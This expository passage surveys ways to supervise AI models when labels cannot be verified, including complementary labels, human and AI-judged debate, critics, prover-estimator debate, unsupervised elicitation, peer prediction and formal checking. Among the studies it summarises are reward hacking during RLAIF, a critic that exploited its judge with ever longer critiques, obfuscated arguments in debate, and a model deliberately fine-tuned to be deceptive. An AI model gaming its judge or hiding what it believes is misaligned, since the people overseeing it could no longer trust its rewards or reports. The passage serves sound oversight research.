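Each answer option falls within one specialist's field. For every question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the option in their field is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" only rules out that option.

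Suppose each question has *K* options and the model's accuracy is *A*. When the model is right, its answer is never the option the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, its answer is one of *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out that particular one with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If *q* is the share of these questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, then

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

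For example, if a specialist ruled out one option on each of 300 four-option questions and the model chose that option 30 times, *q* is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. These 30 errors imply about 90 in total, because two in three wrong answers fall on options that nobody ruled out.

The formula assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out, so the developer picks the specialist at random. If annotators could choose which option to exclude, they would probably exclude the most obviously wrong one, which the model would also rarely choose. If the model chose the excluded option only six times in 300, the formula would give an accuracy of 94%, even if the true figure were still 70%.

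Complementary labels carry less information than ordinary ones, so a developer needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many to estimate a model's accuracy equally precisely, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. That is about four times as many for four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 times as many for 16 options and 20% accuracy. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, complementary labels gave an estimate of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19.4%. On medical abstracts, where the model was right much more often, the estimates were 68.8% and 70.4%.

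Yin and colleagues also used the estimated accuracy to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining calls to a model. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, but the researchers generated all the complementary labels from known answers, so their simulated specialists never made mistakes. If real specialists wrongly said "no" to one in ten of the correct options in their own field, the estimate in the four-option example would fall from 70% to about 64%. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which an essay or a research plan does not have.

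### Debates in front of people who don't know the answer

In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers can test debate and other ways of helping judges by giving non-experts questions that experts have already answered.

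In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Some read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

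| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than chance. If the judges' errors are equally common in both directions, their *J*, the measure of a checker's usefulness introduced earlier, is only about 0.15. Rewards based on their verdicts would favor correct answers on average but be very noisy. The weighted vote roughly doubles *J* to 0.31. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve their accuracy.

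*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than a single adviser. Judges' final verdicts had a correlation of 0.41 with the truth after a debate, compared with 0.20 after a consultation. The benefit was greatest for judges who already held mainstream beliefs, which is a drawback if the aim is to correct false beliefs.

Rhetoric can sway the people who judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to early information. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it accused the real culprit. The effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller, because the researchers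 kept only rewrites that had already changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

Human judges are too slow to score every answer in reinforcement learning, so developers would probably use an AI judge for most of them. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

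Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest a reason for such differences. They tested five pairs of a strong model and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. The strong model proposed an answer, and a critic, played by the same model, agreed or disagreed with it. In three pairs, the critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, developers can test whether it judges answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks its criticism. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's opening statement.

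*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model trains on such verdicts. The researchers trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. When the model trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the answer, kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

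The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers set a 150-word limit. They acknowledge that the limit can also keep a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly. Because the researchers had the answers, they could see that the critic was winning unfairly. Developers would not have the answers to questions nobody can settle.

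### Evidence without a verdict

People who know a model is usually right tend to defer to it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people on questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to a model that was right 75% of the time, and were told it was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting all of the model's answers. Reading arguments for both options before the conversation did not improve overall accuracy, though it helped on questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were false.

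*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that fact-checking was more accurate when people judged only the sentences an AI was unsure about than when either people or the AI judged all of them. On 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

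Accuracy reached 91.3% when people could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations. When they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence as well, they relied on it too much. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as people gained practice, so developers would need to keep testing whether it still helps. This approach suits claims that an annotator could look up with enough time, but a search engine can't help if nobody has published the answer.

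### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate may fail even with a careful judge. Suppose a model defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which one step is wrong. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step to attack. If the opponent has to pick a step at random, the judge will see the flaw in one debate out of 100 on average.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats it as the main way a debate could fail to reach the conclusion that a full examination of the argument would support. Adding judges or giving them more practice does not help, because nobody ever shows them the flaw.

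*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. One AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw. In the 100-step argument, it could give every step a probability of 99%. If the errors are independent, the whole argument then has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of being sound. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

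But a correct argument in 100 steps could fail in the same way. The guarantee therefore requires the prover to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. For example, a programmer could run several overlapping tests so that the case for the program doesn't rest on any single one. Under the rules, a true claim with no stable argument is rejected, to avoid the risk of accepting a false one. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. The result is mathematical, and it is not yet known whether real models and human judges can follow these rules.

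### Training on easier questions

Annotators who cannot grade hard questions can often grade easy ones, and a model trained on the easy ones may apply what it learns to the hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation. It requires reliable labels on the easy questions and some reason to expect that the hard ones call for the same skill.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simpler planning problems and tested them on more complex ones. Every training method helped except ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with GRPO helped most. *MetaLint* (2025) trained models to find breaches of simple coding guidelines that a program can check. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B got worse at applying harder guidelines, apparently because it had memorised the training examples. Preference training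 afterwards improved generalisation.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), by contrast, concludes that training only on easy or only on hard questions does not generalize well across the full range of difficulty. Part of the disagreement may come from how each study defines difficulty. This paper ranks questions by how often models get them right, while the planning study used the complexity of the problem. A question that most models fail may need something they never learned, whereas a plan with more steps needs more of the same skill.

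A model can't work out the capital of Toledo District from the capitals of larger places. At best, training on easy facts teaches it to recall facts it already knows. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on well-known facts still failed nearly all the questions it had failed before, which suggests that this rarely happens.

Training on easy questions also does not determine whether the model will report the truth on hard ones or repeat human mistakes, as Christiano and colleagues' human simulator does.

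### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without human labels altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of claims as true or false, and looks for labels that fit together. It gives each set of labels the score

*U* = α Σ ln P(label *i* | claim *i* and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions.

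The first part of the score, weighted by α, measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. The second part penalises labels that cannot all be right, such as "true" for two different answers to the same sum. Without this penalty, the method could score well by calling every claim true.

Suppose there are four claims, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three. The logarithms add up to about −0.42. If a different set of labels followed no pattern the model could recognise and each had a probability of 0.5, the sum would be −2.77. ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or changes one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

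On grade-school maths and TruthfulQA, models trained on ICM's labels were as accurate as models trained on correct ones. On a task people find hard, guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, ICM reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators. The researchers then used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety, but worse on maths and code.

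ICM can only find a distinction that the model already makes. The researchers showed this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The model had no way to learn this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

### What the elicitation results depended on

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that much simpler methods produce most of ICM's gains. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Such examples can't teach the model which claims are true, but they show it what the task is. The models evidently had most of the necessary ability already, so the benchmarks were not a demanding test.

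Shrivastava and colleagues also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA test: its check for contradictions used the true labels to decide which answers had to receive the same verdict. If the model recognised one false answer, the check could reveal that others were false too. When the researchers ran the published ICM code on pairs of chat answers, the accuracy of the labels reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Without correct labels, nobody could know when to stop such a run. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples improved accuracy by roughly ten points with correct labels, while the simple unsupervised methods gained little or collapsed. The researchers did not test ICM at that size.

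In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested several related methods under harder conditions. When the methods had to judge whether political statements were true, almost all produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than whether they were true. In another test, adding a note that somebody agreed with one of two maths solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points.

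The methods also didn't distinguish questions that have a factual answer from those that don't. When the researchers mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, the methods gave about the same confidence to both. Methods trained on easy questions had similar problems, and combining them with unsupervised methods helped only partly. The study used a substitute for ICM that needs less compute and did not fine-tune any models, so it doesn't show how much these problems would affect ICM itself.

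The political test shows that labels can agree with each other without being true. Labels that follow any consistent pattern can predict each other, whether the pattern is truth, political leaning or popular belief. For example, a model that wrongly treats the best-known town in every district as its capital can label all claims that these towns are capitals "true" without contradicting itself.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

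Peer prediction compares the answers of several models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it from economic research on how to elicit honest reports that nobody can check. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer it read earns

ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer).

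If reading an answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, the answer scores ln 3, or about 1.10. The answer scores 0 if the estimate doesn't change, and about −0.69 if it falls to 0.1. The expert needs to predict what the others will say, but doesn't need to know who is right.

The researchers used these scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned to be deceptive. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times the expert's size. Peer prediction could therefore be useful where the grader has much less knowledge than the model.

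If participants and experts start with the same assumptions about how answers relate to each other, honest reporting is provably an equilibrium, so no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others report honestly. No other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward. A weaker version of this guarantee holds even if their assumptions differ, provided the group is large and varied enough.

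An honest report can still be false. Suppose most participants believe that Belmopan is the capital of Toledo District. The answer "Belmopan" on its own helps the expert predict what the others will say, while the correct answer, "Punta Gorda", may not. A participant who also explained why people confuse the two towns might help the expert predict the mistake, and so earn a good score for the correct answer, but only if the expert can use the explanation. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to catching a model that hides what it believes than to correcting a false belief that all the models share.

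### Answers that time or software will settle

Some questions have no answer yet but will have one later. A developer can have a model forecast whether a company will miss a debt payment by March, then use the outcome as the label. Nobody has to know the answer in advance, but somebody must word the question clearly enough to settle it afterwards. The developer can score forecasts with the squared penalty described earlier, which rewards honest probabilities.

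A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for one who says 60%. Chance affects the result so much that it takes more than 300 independent questions of this kind to tell the two forecasters apart reliably. Waiting for that many outcomes can take months or years. Using past events is faster, but the model may have read about them in pretraining, and training would then reward memory instead of forecasting. Related events, such as elections in neighbouring states, also tend to turn out the same way, so they provide less information than the same number of independent events.

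A proof checker such as Lean can immediately verify every step of a mathematical proof written for it, and no expert needs to judge the reasoning of a proof it accepts. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, learned by reinforcement learning from proofs that Lean had checked, and it solved three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean can also settle doubts about human work. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a difficult proof by him and Dustin Clausen, because he was not completely sure of it. Volunteers finished checking it in Lean in 2022, in a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

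People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A translation that leaves out a condition can turn a hard problem into an easy one, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. This error is easier to look for than one in a long proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter. But if developers use Lean to reward a model, a mistake in the statement has the same effect as a mistake in an answer key.

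Many hard questions can't be checked against future events or with a proof checker such as Lean. No future event will reveal whether a different treaty would have prevented a war, or why a particular patient recovered. The only record of an obscure person's birthplace may be lost. Lean can't verify whether legal advice is sound or a summary is fair, and people may never agree on whether a policy is just. For these questions, developers have to rely on partial knowledge, on judges, or on whether answers agree with each other.

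### What to do with one unverified label

Suppose an annotator has written "Belmopan" for the capital of Toledo District and adds that it was a guess. A developer could deal with the label in this order:

1. **Wait, if something will settle the question.** Keep the example out of training until an event, a reference work or a program provides the answer. The best support comes from Zhu and Kang's SQL experiment, in which models did better when trained on corrected examples. That shows the value of correct labels, but not how long it is worth waiting for one.
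2. **Seek partial information.** Show the annotator search results without an AI's verdict, or ask a randomly chosen specialist whether their option is the answer. Jain and colleagues' results with real annotators support showing evidence. The support for ruling options out comes from mathematics and simulated specialists. A ruled-out option is useful for scoring a model's answers, but it is not an answer for the model to imitate.
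3. **Record the annotator's confidence separately from the answer.** When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Confidence may be a poorer guide on other kinds of question, so developers should first test it on questions with known answers. Keeping it out of the answer's wording also prevents the model from imitating the annotator's doubt about facts it knows.
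4. **Discard the label if it is still a guess.** The results in *When Self-Belief Misleads* support removing wrong labels, and those of Gekhman and colleagues support removing facts the model doesn't know. Discarding has a cost, because it removes hard questions more often than easy ones.

Developers should not automatically replace a discarded answer with "I don't know". Kang and colleagues' results support using that label only if the model itself consistently fails the question.
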